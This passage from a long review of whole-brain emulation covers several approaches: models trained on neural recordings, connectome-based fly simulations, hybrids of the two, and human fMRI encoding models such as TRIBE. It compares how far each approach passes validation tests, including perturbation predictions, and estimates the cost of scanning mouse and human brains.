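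The researchers then repeated the search with information about the circuit's layout, including which connections exist but not how strong they are or whether they excite or inhibit. The best program from this search did far better on the fourth kind of motion, and its connection error was more than 30 times lower. Part of the drop in error came from the layout itself, which ruled out connections within the group of 24. But the program learned the correct pattern of excitation and inhibition, and the relative strengths, from activity.

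When the researchers removed the sensory input from the simulated fish's own equations, the equations predicted its activity worse than a simple average did. A benchmark that ranks models by forecasting error but leaves out the sensory input could therefore rank the true mechanism below that average. Lueckmann and colleagues recommend judging models mainly on new types of stimuli or on interventions.

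The experiment shows that a model with the wrong connections can still make very accurate predictions, even when it runs on its own output. This circuit is tiny and the researchers could observe all of it, so the result doesn't establish how often models of real brains go wrong in the same way.

### Simulated interventions

Researchers can freely stimulate any neuron in a model of a whole brain. Fatehmanesh Vegas and colleagues used their zebrafish model to look for patterns of neural activity that would produce new behavior. Random stimulation produced only a few behaviors, all common in the recordings. The researchers then had an optimizer adjust the activity of individual neurons over four time steps until the behavior network produced a chosen output. This produced a much wider range of behaviors, including some that were rare in the recordings.

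Fatehmanesh Vegas and colleagues see this as a way to choose experiments before trying them on live fish, but they didn't test any of the patterns in one. Optimizers are good at finding a network's mistakes. The optimizer could find a pattern for which the network predicts an unusual movement, even though a real brain would never produce that pattern or the pattern wouldn't cause that movement in a fish.

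Other groups run similar experiments on models. The zebrafish maximum entropy study uses "virtual resection", which removes regions from the model to see which ones keep its activity in a healthy range. *Ensemble dynamics and information flow deduction from whole-brain imaging data* describes "virtual optogenetics" in a model of the worm. The researchers switched on one of two neurons, AVEL or AVER, and tracked the effect on a third, AVAR, repeating each test ten times and subtracting the activity from control runs. These results are predictions, and they become evidence about a model only when someone performs the same intervention on an animal.

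### Interventions checked in real mice

Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations*. The data came from mice that had learned to wait a second after feeling a whisker move and then, at a tone, lick a spout for water. The researchers fitted networks of 1,500 neurons to recordings from six areas of the cortex and to jaw movements. They matched each model neuron to a recorded one, but the recorded neurons came from different sessions and mice, so each network combined data from several animals.

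They compared two main designs. In the generic network, any neuron could connect to any other and could excite some neurons while inhibiting others. In the biologically informed network, as in the cortex, each neuron either excited all its targets or inhibited them all, and inhibitory neurons connected only within their own area. This network also produced discrete spikes. Neither network was trained on any trial in which experimenters had disturbed the brain.

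In the real experiments, light shut down one area at a time by exciting its inhibitory neurons. The researchers did the same in the networks and compared the change in how often the animal licked:

error = |change in lick probability in mice − change in the network|

The average error in predicting the effects of interventions was 21 percentage points for the generic network and 16 for the biologically informed one. But the generic network had fitted ordinary held-out trials better, so a researcher choosing by that measure would have picked the model that was worse at predicting interventions.

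The reason was clearer in a simulated test with two areas, A and B. In one circuit, A drove B, but B did not drive A. In the other, the areas drove each other. Without intervention, the two circuits behaved almost identically, and A responded in about half of all trials. Shutting down B should have left that rate unchanged in the one-way circuit and lowered it by 3 percentage points in the two-way circuit, but in the generic networks A then responded in every trial. Across all the simulated interventions, the generic networks were wrong by 48.5 percentage points on average, and the biologically informed ones by 7. The two wiring rules accounted for most of the improvement. Without them, exciting B's inhibitory neurons could directly affect A, which doesn't happen in the real circuit.

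An average error of 16 points in real mice is an improvement, but still too large for the model to pass the test. The model accurately predicted the effects of shutting down three of the areas but underestimated the effects of shutting down the other three. Each intervention affected a whole area, and the experimenters measured only behavior during it, so the test can't show whether the rest of the brain reacted as predicted. Sourmpis and colleagues don't rule out that larger datasets or other architectures would improve a model's predictions as much as biological rules do.

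They also used a fitted network as a stand-in for a mouse and showed that stimulating a few dozen well-chosen neurons in the network could increase or reduce its simulated jaw movements. Nobody has yet tried this on the mice.

### The digital sphinx

*The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026) tested the intuition that realistic behavior is more convincing evidence than a correlation between two sets of numbers by giving a worm's brain control of a fly's body. The paper was a response to a wave of virtual animals that some people had called "emulations" or "uploads".

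The brain was a network based on the connectome of *C. elegans*, including all 302 neurons. The number of synapses between two neurons set the strength of their connection, and the sending neuron's neurotransmitter determined whether the connection was excitatory or inhibitory. The body was a physics simulation of a fruit fly, with 42 actuators that moved its six legs and 148 sensors that measured the angles of its legs and body and how those angles were changing.

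The researchers connected the fly's sensors to the worm's 82 sensory neurons at random, ignoring whether a neuron normally detects touch, chemicals or something else. At the other end, they added an artificial network, the decoder, to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces on the fly's legs. The whole system works like this:

input to the worm network = P × (fly's sensor readings)

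worm activity(t) = W(worm activity(t − 1), input)

leg forces = D(activity of the worm's motor neurons)

P is the random set of connections, W is the worm network and D is the decoder. The researchers kept P and W fixed and trained only D, using reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network by trial and error to increase its reward. Here the reward was for matching the leg movements of real flies.

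The fly walked with realistic joint angles and coordination between its legs. The worm's neurons were active in regular cycles, but only because the stepping legs kept sending them rhythmic signals. Worms have no legs, and a fly uses more motor neurons to control its legs than a worm has neurons in total. Brunton and colleagues conclude that the model reveals nothing about either animal. They argue that a randomly connected network would have worked equally well, because all the learning happened in D.

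The three scientists who reviewed *The digital sphinx* for the journal eLife agreed with the warning but wanted more evidence. One asked the researchers to try the random network, which they had not done, or to shuffle the worm's connections. Without such a comparison, nobody can tell whether the worm's wiring helped. Two reviewers noted that worms also move rhythmically, so the decoder might have drawn on a real rhythm-generating circuit. Visual navigation could also be much harder than walking to produce with the wrong brain. The version published in August 2026 is the unrevised original.

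One reviewer also asked how anyone could have recognized that a model was meaningless without knowing in advance. One test for an activity-trained model is to compare its internal activity with recordings from the animal. The sphinx would probably fail, since its neurons follow the rhythm of legs that a worm doesn't have. Researchers could also replace the supposed brain with a random network, or silence some of its neurons and check whether the behavior changes as it does in the animal.

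Activity-trained models share a weakness with the sphinx, a wiring-based model with a trained decoder. In Mitelut's scheme, E turns brain states into behavior. If E is powerful enough and its builders train it further in a virtual body, it could produce good behavior from a poor model of the brain. Realistic movement is therefore weak evidence that a model works like the brain, unless the activity driving the movement is also realistic.

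### From weak tests to strong ones

The table lists six tests, from weakest to strongest, with the best results from the models described so far. The order holds only for models that also pass the weaker tests. This condition matters because the sphinx produced good free-running behavior without matching any animal's neural activity.

| Test | What the model has to do | Best result | Animal |
|---|---|---|---|
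| Held-out prediction | Predict new recordings made in familiar conditions | Passed, in the sense of clearly beating simple guesses | Mouse (visual cortex), larval zebrafish |
| New stimuli | Predict responses to types of stimuli that were not in the training data | Passed for several kinds of images and motion | Mouse (visual cortex, head fixed) |
| Free-running behavior | Produce realistic activity and behavior while running on its own output | Partly passed: single trials of one task, with only a jaw to move | Mouse (six cortical areas) |
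| Perturbation | Predict the effects of silencing, stimulating or damaging neurons | Partly passed: average error of 16 percentage points in licking | Mouse (six cortical areas) |
| Learning | Change with experience as the animal does | Not tested | None |
| Retained individual memory | Show what a particular animal learned before the recordings began | Not tested | None |

The test on new stimuli exposed the faulty program in the simulated fish, so passing it is better evidence than held-out prediction alone, but it isn't conclusive. Wang and colleagues' model predicts responses to many new stimuli, yet Bertram and colleagues found that the model processes images differently from a mouse.

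Perturbation ranks higher because it can distinguish models that make the same predictions about an undisturbed brain. It also provides an independent check, whereas zebrafish modelers, as Zanichelli and colleagues note, rely mainly on recorded activity both to fit their models and to validate them. A stronger test than the one in mice would silence small groups of neurons and compare the model with the animal on both behavior and the response of the rest of the brain.

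A test of learning would put the animal and the model through the same new experiences, then compare how fast they improve, what mistakes they make and what they still do correctly a day later. The mice in Sourmpis and colleagues' study had learned their task before the recordings, so the networks copied the finished skill and did not have to reproduce how the mice learned it.

The hardest test is whether a model retains an animal's memories, because the answer must not appear in the training data. Suppose researchers teach each of 20 mice to fear either a high tone or a low one, chosen at random. They then record the mice for weeks without playing either tone, fit a model to each mouse, and play both tones to the models. A model of a typical mouse would be right about half the time. The chance of getting at least 15 of the 20 right by luck is about 2%, so a score that high would be good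 evidence that the models had retained something specific to individual mice. The models could do this only if the memory had left some trace in the mice's activity during those weeks.

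## Models built from wiring diagrams, and hybrids

Models built from wiring diagrams have progressed furthest in the fruit fly. Simulations that run the fly's connectome with almost no fitting reproduce feeding and some reflexes, but not yet standing up or walking on six legs. Hybrids take a network's connections from a scan and train the parameters the scan doesn't provide. They have predicted how dozens of types of neuron respond to what a fly sees.

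### A worm and a fly brain

Lei Ma's team published BAAIWorm, a model of *C. elegans* with a simulated body, in December 2024, according to the National Biomedical Imaging Center's *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans*. The team based the model on the connectome and experimental data on neural activity, and gave its neurons realistic shapes. The neurons move the body, and the movement changes what the worm senses next. The model zigzags toward a target as real worms do. Its synapses are fixed, so it can't learn, and it doesn't represent any particular worm.

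In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024), Shiu, Sterne and colleagues simulated 127,400 neurons of an adult fly's brain. Each is an integrate-and-fire neuron whose voltage leaks back toward rest between inputs. When neuron j spikes, the voltage of neuron i changes by

W × (number of synapses from j to i) × (+1 if j is excitatory, −1 if it is inhibitory)

The synapse counts came from the connectome, and software predicted each neuron's chemical transmitter, which determines whether the neuron excites or inhibits the neurons it connects to. The only free parameter was W, the effect of a single synapse.

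The researchers stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons and watched MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. MN9 fired in every simulation with the real connection strengths, but in only 1 of 100 with shuffled ones. They then used light to activate 106 types of neuron in real flies, one type at a time. The model predicted that 11 types would extend the proboscis, and 10 of them did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but 4 of them did.

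The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. Always predicting "no effect" would have been right 87% of the time, so the more impressive result is that the model found 10 of the 14 effective types with only one false alarm. It passed this real perturbation test without any training on brain activity.

Some of the model's mistakes have clear causes. Activating a cell type called Phantom makes real flies extend the proboscis, probably because Phantom inhibits a second neuron that normally inhibits the feeding circuit. In the model, every neuron is silent until something stimulates it, so inhibiting the second neuron had no effect. The model also missed the role of a cell type called Usnea. That role seems to depend on neuropeptides, slow chemical signals that the model omits.

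### Giving the fly a body

The company Eon Systems later connected this brain model to a simulated body. Human Progress' *The first multi behavior brain upload*, a repost of the company's announcement, reports that the brain model predicts motor behavior with 95% accuracy. That figure probably comes from the test of 106 cell types, which involved a single motor neuron and no walking.

A fly's nerve cord, the equivalent of a spinal cord, controls its legs, but the brain scan left it out. Two newer connectomes include it: BANC, from a female, and MaleCNS, from a male. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) describes a network of 172,433 neurons built from BANC, with the parameters of Shiu's model unchanged. The researchers tested 15 pathways with known functions. Seven met criteria set in advance and stopped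 working when the researchers rewired the network. The pathway that triggers the escape jump failed because it relies partly on direct electrical contacts between neurons, which the connectome doesn't include. It worked once the researchers added a connection by hand.

In a simulated body, the network reached 95% of 32 odor sources. A rewired network, in which each neuron kept its number of connections but had different partners, reached 18%. This looks like strong evidence that the real wiring can support navigation.

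Muñoz Arias (2026), in *The cyborg fly*, rebuilt the setup and reached a different conclusion. Minnick's team had written rules to connect the network to the body, including one that adjusted the fly's turning according to the balance between neurons that promote approach and neurons that promote avoidance. In the rebuilt version, this rule steered the fly, and the network supplied only a single number for that balance. Rewiring the network could corrupt the number, which would make the whole behavior seem to depend on the real wiring. The digital sphinx had a similar flaw, though there a trained decoder produced the behavior.

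Muñoz Arias also ran both connectomes in bodies with several kinds of artificial muscle. Sugar made both flies extend the proboscis, and their legs resisted a push. The leg circuits produced a rhythm only after Muñoz Arias replaced the spiking neurons with simpler units whose firing rates vary smoothly. Neither fly could hold itself up, and both tipped over with all six legs on the ground. Walking and stable flight required engineered controllers, which the connectome could steer.

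Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?*, tested what the real wiring contributes to leg movement. They simulated the leg circuits of two male flies and scored how well opposing muscles alternated:

score = average over muscle pairs of −(correlation between extensor and flexor activity)

A pair counted as zero if either side was barely active. Many rewired networks had a stronger rhythm than the real ones, so rhythm is weak evidence that a model's wiring matters. Coordination is better evidence, because the real wiring scored 0.31 in one fly and 0.17 in the other, while the best rewired networks scored about 0.15 and 0.08. In the real wiring, neurons that excite one muscle tend to inhibit the opposing muscle through an intermediate neuron, and none of the rewired networks had this arrangement.

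### What the scan leaves out

The review *Connectomes* describes a simulation of this kind as "a twin of the wiring" running in a single state. Any errors in the inferred signs and strengths of the connections carry over into the simulation.

Minnick and colleagues' model of smell shows how large these errors can be. In real flies, an odor activates 5–10% of the Kenyon cells, which store associations with odors. In the network as scanned, any odor activated about 68% of them. The software had also mislabeled as excitatory a neuron that normally quiets these cells. Activity fell to the range seen in real flies only after the researchers cut the output of one class of neurons to 15% of its original strength.

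The connectome includes no rule for learning either, so Minnick and colleagues added one, in which dopamine weakens certain synapses. The simulated fly then learned to avoid an odor it had previously approached. With the unadjusted wiring, training on one odor weakened the response to another just as much. The simulation is a good demonstration that the circuit can support learning when researchers supply the rule.

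None of these fly studies tested whether a model retained something the scanned fly had learned. Simulating feeding doesn't test this, because feeding depends on wiring that flies share. In Muñoz Arias's simulations, MN9 still responded to sugar after neurons of the same type had swapped partners. The leg reflex, however, depended on finer details in most of the tests.

Those details may be hard to copy accurately. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) finds that, in the circuit that tracks a fly's heading, differences between reconstructions can be about as large as differences between flies. In the study's pilot, changing all the weights of trained networks by 1% in the most damaging direction raised the median heading error from 3 degrees to 21. Small errors in tracing or estimating synapses could therefore erase what distinguishes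 one individual's circuit from another's.

### The cost of scanning a mouse or a human

Scanning has become much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron, compared with roughly $100 in recent zebrafish projects. Mouse neurons are larger and more branched, and Schons estimates that proofreading alone costs about $1,000 for each one. The table gives Schons's figures for whole brains, including a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a research charity.

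| Brain | Assumptions | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | Another connectome, with proofreading mostly automated | Low hundreds of thousands of dollars |
| Mouse | Wellcome Trust, with 2023 methods and up to 17 years of work | $200–300 million for imaging, plus $7–21 billion for proofreading |
| Mouse | First connectome, with newer methods | $100 million in one passage, low hundreds of millions in another |
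| Mouse | Each later connectome | Tens of millions of dollars |
| Human | First connectome, extrapolated from the mouse | About $100 billion |
| Human | Each later connectome | Tens of billions of dollars |

The lower mouse figures depend on automating the proofreading. Google's PATHFINDER software reduces the human work about 80-fold, which would bring the Wellcome Trust's proofreading estimate down to roughly $90–260 million. Expansion microscopy could make imaging cheaper. The research organization E11 Bio is labeling neurons with combinations of proteins so that software can tell them apart. Nobody has used these methods on a whole mouse brain. A US program that began in 2023 aims to scan about a thirtieth of one by 2028.

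The human figures are much less certain, because Schons just multiplies the mouse figures by 1,000. The earlier estimate for imaging a mouse brain is 80 microscope-years. A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume, so imaging one with the same machines would take about 190,000 microscope-years.

Computing power is less of an obstacle than data. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 graphics processors (GPUs), running 120 times slower than real time. But they had to extrapolate the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show individual cells.

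### Training what the wiring leaves open

Hybrids use a connectome to limit what a network can learn. The best-known example is a model of the fly's motion-detecting circuits by Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*. They gave each real neuron a counterpart in the network and allowed connections only where the connectome has synapses. In simplified form, the voltage vᵢ of neuron i follows

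τ × dvᵢ/dt = −vᵢ + bᵢ + Σⱼ a × sᵢⱼ × nᵢⱼ × max(vⱼ, 0) + light input

The number of synapses nᵢⱼ and the sign sᵢⱼ come from biological data. Training sets the speed τ and resting level b for each type of neuron, and the strength a of one synapse for each pair of connected types. The model therefore has only 734 numbers to learn for 45,669 neurons and 1.5 million connections. Without the connectome, it would have more than a million to learn.

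The researchers then trained the network to detect motion in film clips, without using any recordings of neural activity. A small decoder turned the network's activity into an estimate of the motion. Detecting motion requires comparing different moments, but the decoder received activity from only one moment at a time, so the fly network had to do the comparison. The digital sphinx's decoder was not limited to one moment at a time.

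The researchers trained 50 versions and compared the best ten with results from 26 experimental studies. Together, these versions correctly predicted whether each of 32 cell types prefers light or dark, and they identified the T4 and T5 neurons as motion detectors. Accurate predictions required both the wiring and training on the task. With the real wiring but random values for the 734 numbers, the network predicted light and dark preferences well but directions of motion poorly. When it was trained on the task with only the information about which cell types connect, it predicted neural activity poorly.

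Even so, the wiring and the task didn't determine a single solution. One kind of T4 neuron responds to upward motion in real flies. In some trained versions of the model it did the same, in others it responded to downward motion, and in others it had no preferred direction. The average task errors of the upward and downward groups differed by only 0.4%, so task performance barely distinguished the versions that got the direction right from those that reversed it.

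*FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) tested all 50 versions further. Real flies turn in response to a certain stationary pattern of light and shade, as if it were moving. For each of the pattern's two orientations, only 3 versions responded as flies do, and no version did so for both. Silencing T4 and T5 nearly abolished motion detection in 40 versions but had less effect in the other 10. A model can therefore have the right wiring, do the task well and still work differently from the animal.

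Another hybrid, *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026), uses the connectome as the layout of a network that learns to move a simulated fly. Success here is weaker evidence for the wiring, because training can compensate for bad connections. Guan and colleagues cite earlier work in which real wiring lost most of its apparent advantage in trained networks when the comparison networks had the same number of connections per neuron.

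### Using recordings to choose between models

A few recordings can settle much of what the wiring leaves open. Suppose A connects to B through ten synapses and B connects to C through ten more, but the strength of one synapse is unknown in both cases:

B = 10 × g₁ × A

C = 10 × g₂ × B

If an input of 10 at A produces 40 at C, then g₁ × g₂ = 4. The strengths could be 1 and 4, 2 and 2, or any other pair with the same product. Measuring B once determines both strengths. If B is 20, each is 2.

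In *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar present a theory for large networks with feedback. It uses a "teacher" network that stands in for the brain and a "student" network with the same wiring but different neuron and synapse properties. Training the student to match the teacher's output on a task often leaves its internal activity wrong. Also training it to match the activity of a small subset of the teacher's neurons can correct the rest, and the theory can rank neurons by how useful they would be to record.

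In Lappalainen and colleagues' model, for example, keeping only the versions in which that T4 neuron prefers upward motion also selects the right light and dark preferences for two of its input neurons. This approach needs much less data than the activity-trained one because the connectome has already ruled out most possible connections. The connectome also resolves the earlier example in which an unrecorded neuron C drove both A and B, because the scan would show that A has no synapse onto B.

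The theory assumes that the student model has the correct wiring and the right kind of equations. If the real circuit also uses neuropeptides or electrical synapses, fitting the model to a few recordings might only move it toward the wrong parameters.

### Wiring and activity from the same tissue

Hybrids work best with recordings and wiring from the same animal, because otherwise modelers have to match neurons across individuals. The largest mammalian dataset of this kind is MICrONS, which covers a cubic millimeter of mouse visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain. Researchers recorded neurons in a living mouse while it watched videos, then scanned the same tissue to map its wiring. Wang and colleagues used this map to check their model's anatomical predictions.

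*Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap Between Artificial and Cortical Neural Activities* reports that the dataset links activity to anatomy for nearly 12,000 excitatory neurons. Networks that started from this wiring did better on decision-making tasks than networks without it. That suggests the wiring is a useful starting point for learning, but it doesn't show that the networks do the tasks as a mouse does. Proofreading of the whole volume was still going on in early 2026, and many axons enter it from unscanned parts of the brain.

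The larval zebrafish whose activity ZAPBench uses may provide the first such dataset for most of a vertebrate's brain. The project has cost more than $10 million since 2019 and taken hundreds of attempts, and Schons expected the fish's full connectome to be ready in 2026. Modelers could then give a forecasting network the fish's connections and test whether it predicts better, particularly when something disturbs the brain. In mice, Sourmpis and colleagues found that even general wiring rules improved predictions under such disturbances.

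### A model that learned like the animals

Researchers can also build a realistic circuit without a scan or training on recordings. The Picower Institute describes a model from Dartmouth, MIT and Stony Brook that combines small circuits of a few neurons into four brain regions. Its synapses change with experience, and one region releases bursts of the neuromodulator acetylcholine, which make the model try different actions early in learning.

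The model had to sort patterns of dots into two categories, a task the team had previously given to lab animals. It learned at nearly the same erratic pace as the animals, and two of its regions became more synchronized as it improved, as they do in real brains. About 20% of its neurons were most active before mistakes. The researchers thought this was a quirk of the model until they found similar neurons in their old animal recordings, where nobody had noticed them.

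This is better evidence about learning than any of the activity-trained models has provided. But the builders adjusted the design until it met constraints known from real brains, so the model depended indirectly on animal data. It covers one simple task and doesn't copy a particular animal. Many different circuits might also learn the same task at a similar pace.

### Distilling a finished emulation

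Activity-trained models could also come after a scan. If researchers had a working emulation built from a connectome, they could distill it by running it through many situations and training a smaller network on the results, instead of on data from human volunteers. The smaller network could then replace the emulation wherever it was accurate enough.

The reason to do this is to reduce the hardware needed. Schons estimates that a model of the human brain made of even the simplest neurons would need about 20,000 GPUs and would still run slowly, because the processors would spend most of their time moving data. A student model might need far fewer GPUs, but nobody knows how far a brain can be compressed.

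An emulation would also give researchers the complete access that a living brain doesn't, so they could train the student on cause and effect:

training error = error on behavior + λ × error on internal activity + μ × error on the effects of interventions

Here μ sets the weight of the interventions. For a living human brain, the data for this last term barely exist.

The student would probably learn to copy the next few seconds of behavior more easily than how a person's memories and opinions change over a year, which might require examples that last a year. Even if the emulation ran at full speed on 20,000 GPUs, one such example would take about 175 million GPU-hours. Running an emulated person through years of experience to produce training data could also be morally wrong, if the emulation is conscious. And because the student would copy the teacher's errors, distillation can reduce the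 computation an emulation needs without making it more faithful to the brain.

### Whether the two routes compete

The two routes compete for funding, and they are alternatives for anyone who only needs predictions. A researcher who wants to know how mouse visual cortex responds to a new film can use Wang and colleagues' model today, without waiting for a mouse connectome.

For strict emulation, wiring diagrams and activity recordings each provide something the other lacks. The fly model built from wiring alone reproduced feeding and reflexes, but the strengths and speeds of its neurons had to be guessed. The simulated zebrafish showed that a model trained only on activity can make accurate forecasts with the wrong connections. The hybrids suggest that a connectome greatly reduces the amount of recording needed, which matters because recordings are the scarcest resource for activity-trained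 models.

Zanichelli and colleagues expect connectomes of ever larger brains to become feasible, while single-neuron recordings continue to cover only a small part of those brains. A mouse emulation would then have to combine a full scan with partial recordings, and use the shape, connections and molecules of the remaining neurons to infer how they behave. In May 2026, the Allen Institute also listed this kind of inference among the steps that a human emulation would require. Researchers could develop it by training networks on tissue for which they have both wiring and activity data, so the methods used to train models on activity may turn out to be most useful for inferring what a scan doesn't show.

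## Models trained on human brain recordings

Nobody has a human connectome, so researchers modeling a human brain today must rely on recordings. The leading model predicts how a viewer's brain responds to a film and captures about 30% of the variation that the film could explain. It doesn't produce speech, decisions or movement. Other researchers use human recordings to improve ordinary AI systems, with small gains so far. Models trained only on behavior can already imitate many human choices.

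### How much data there is

Most of the data for these models comes from fMRI. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026) combined eight datasets in which people watched films or listened to stories. Four people supplied about 67 hours of data each, while the 695 people in the four broadest datasets averaged less than an hour.

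The table compares this collection with some of the larger public datasets recorded by other methods. MEG (magnetoencephalography) measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head.

| Method | Dataset | People | Hours | Channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fMRI | Courtois NeuroMod, the part in the combined collection | 4 | 269 | About 29,000 locations after processing |
| fMRI | All eight datasets combined | 720 | 1,118 | About 29,000 locations after processing |
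| EEG | Temple University Hospital EEG Corpus | About 15,000 | About 27,000 | Usually 20–30 electrodes |
| MEG | LibriBrain | 1 | Over 50 | 306 sensors |
| Implanted electrodes | Brain Treebank | 10 | 43 | 1,688 electrodes |

The EEG corpus is by far the largest, but it consists of hospital recordings, mostly of patients who weren't doing any particular task. The fMRI collection includes 20,484 locations on the surface of the cortex. The cortex has roughly 16 billion neurons, so each of these locations represents about 800,000 of them. Stanford's planned 14,000 hours of scans would be about 12 times the eight fMRI datasets combined, but they would still average over huge numbers of cells.

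Recordings of individual neurons are much scarcer. *Brain2Model Transfer* (Aquino, Liu and colleagues, 2025) pooled 17 sessions with six epilepsy patients who had electrodes in their brains. The sessions averaged only 22 neurons each and totaled 371, or about one in every 230 million neurons in a human brain. Wang and colleagues' mouse recordings covered about one in 9,000.

### Predicting the response to a film

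The leading fMRI model is Meta's TRIBE. d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues trained the first version (*TRIBE*, 2025) on the four people with the most hours of fMRI recordings, who had watched six seasons of the sitcom *Friends* and four films.

TRIBE uses three existing AI models, whose weights stay fixed, to process the film's transcript, soundtrack and images. A transformer, the type of network used in language models, combines their internal activity across a couple of minutes of film. A final layer, with separate weights for each person, predicts the fMRI signal in 1,000 patches of cortex every 1.5 seconds. Much of what TRIBE can do therefore comes from models that learned about language, sound and video without any brain data. It learns from the scans how to translate those models' activity into a brain response.

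The model won a 2025 competition with 263 teams. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.32 with the recorded brain signals for a new season of *Friends*, and 0.21 for unfamiliar kinds of film. A correlation of 0.21 corresponds to less than 5% of the variance in the signals. Among the unfamiliar films, the model did best on *Pulp Fiction* (0.26) and worst on a silent Charlie Chaplin film (0.17). The runner-up also scored 0.21, so reaching that score didn't require one unusually good design.

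Much of the remaining variance is noise. To estimate how much, the researchers used two films that each person had watched twice:

highest possible correlation = √(2 / (1 + 1/r))

Here r is the correlation between a person's responses to the two viewings. If r were 0.2, even a perfect model of the film's effects could reach a correlation of only 0.58, and a model that scored 0.31 would have a normalized correlation of 0.54.

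TRIBE's average was 0.54, which is a ratio of correlations. Squaring it gives the share of explainable variance the model captured, about 29% rather than the 54% that d'Ascoli and colleagues report. The model came close to the ceiling in areas that process sound and language.

*Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) shows that common ways of estimating the noise ceiling, including this one, can underestimate the true limit, which makes normalized scores look too good. One reason is that the usual calculations can count predictable changes in a brain's response between viewings as noise. For example, someone who already knows how a film ends may respond differently the second time, and a model that took this into account could predict the difference.

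### Predicting people the model has never scanned

d'Ascoli and colleagues trained the second version, TRIBE v2, on 25 people and 452 hours of fMRI. The often-quoted figure of 720 people includes the 695 they kept for testing. The new version predicts all 29,000 or so locations once a second, including some deep structures, where its correlations are two to three times lower than in the cortex.

For one in ten training examples, the researchers replaced the person-specific layer with a shared layer for an unknown person. The finished model can use this layer to predict a group's average response even if no one in the group has been scanned. In the test dataset where it did best, its prediction had a correlation of nearly 0.4 with the group average, about twice that of a typical participant's own scan.

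A single scan contains noise and personal differences that averaging across people removes. A model trained to predict a typical response avoids both, so it could predict the group's average response better than any one member's scan does, while missing what is distinctive about each person.

Further training on up to an hour of someone's data improved the model's predictions for that person, making them two to four times as accurate as those of a simpler model trained only on that person's data. This supports the two-step plan of starting with a general model and adapting it to an individual, at least for responses to sound and video. Accuracy was still rising steadily as the researchers added hours of data per person.

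They then ran classic psychology experiments on TRIBE v2. It correctly predicted which brain areas respond most to faces, places, bodies and written words. It also correctly predicted that sentences activate the language areas of the left hemisphere more than lists of unconnected words do.

An outside test found a less complete match. In *Can a Neural Encoding Model Replicate an fMRI Visualization Study?*, Nasirzadeh Orang and While (2026) gave the model charts from an earlier fMRI study that compared two chart types. For 11 of 14 regions of cortex, the model correctly predicted which type would produce the stronger response. Guessing would do that well about 3% of the time if the regions were independent, though they aren't. Most of the agreement was in visual areas. The original participants had been answering questions about the charts, a task the researchers had no straightforward way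 to give the model. That may explain the model's weaker results in frontal areas, but it doesn't explain the wrong prediction for a parietal region as easily.

### Why a response to a film isn't a thought

In Mitelut's scheme, each brain state depends on the previous one, and behavior depends on the brain state. TRIBE works differently:

predicted fMRI(t) = F(film, person)

The film is TRIBE's only input that changes from moment to moment. If the film goes dark and silent for ten minutes, a real viewer might plan dinner, remember an argument or decide to leave. TRIBE would make the same prediction every time it was given those ten minutes for the same person, because it has no earlier brain state that could carry a train of thought forward.

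Noise ceilings hide this limitation, as they did for the mouse model. Any difference in brain activity between two viewings counts as noise, even if the viewer's private thoughts caused it, so a model could reach the ceiling without predicting those thoughts.

TRIBE's description of a moment in a film can also include sounds that the viewer hasn't heard yet, because the network that processes the soundtrack works on a minute at a time, in both directions. This is acceptable for analyzing a finished recording, but impossible for a model that has to respond to events as they happen.

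d'Ascoli and colleagues accept the main point. They describe their model as treating the brain as a passive observer and call this a more fundamental limitation than the resolution of fMRI.

Predicted brain responses may not contain much information about what viewers will do. Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay*, ran TRIBE on the first minute of 48 videos and compared the overall strength of its predicted activity with YouTube's record of which moments people replay. After they corrected for position in the video, the average correlation was 0.06, not significantly different from zero or from the 0.04 they got from loudness alone. A more flexible method gave a correlation of 0.47, but only because it had learned the shape that replay graphs tend to share.

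Sahu and Pandey suspect that training on many people averages away the differences that matter for behavior. But they had no scans of people watching these videos, so real brain activity might have failed the same test. TRIBE's surface map also omits a deep reward area that earlier studies had linked to popular choices.

### Human neurons as a teacher

Brain2Model uses human recordings to help a network learn a task, much like Branwen's middle way. Aquino and colleagues tried it on two tasks. In the first, the epilepsy patients watched a series of images and pressed one button if the image was the current target and another if it wasn't. Each time they correctly identified the target, a different image became the target, so they had to remember which one to look for.

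The researchers trained a small recurrent network on the same sequences. As in Branwen's proposal, the training error had one part for the task and one for the brain data, with the brain part weighted by a number α. They reduced the patients' neural activity to seven numbers at each moment. The brain part pushed seven of the network's internal values toward the patients' values for the same trial and away from those for other trials. The task part used the correct answers, not the patients' answers, so training did not reward the network for copying their mistakes.

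The network was right 96.7% of the time without brain data and 98.7% of the time with α at 0.02, which is 60% fewer errors. It also learned faster at that setting. But 0.02 was the best of ten values of α on the test itself, which probably makes the gain look a little larger than it is. The task is also so simple that a few lines of ordinary code could do it perfectly.

In the second task, nine people drove through a virtual city while wearing 64-electrode EEG caps. The researchers used the EEG to help a network compress and reconstruct images of streets from a different driving simulator. The best setting lowered the reconstruction error by 11%, from 0.080 to 0.071. The researchers left out five of the 110 training runs because the error in those runs grew out of control.

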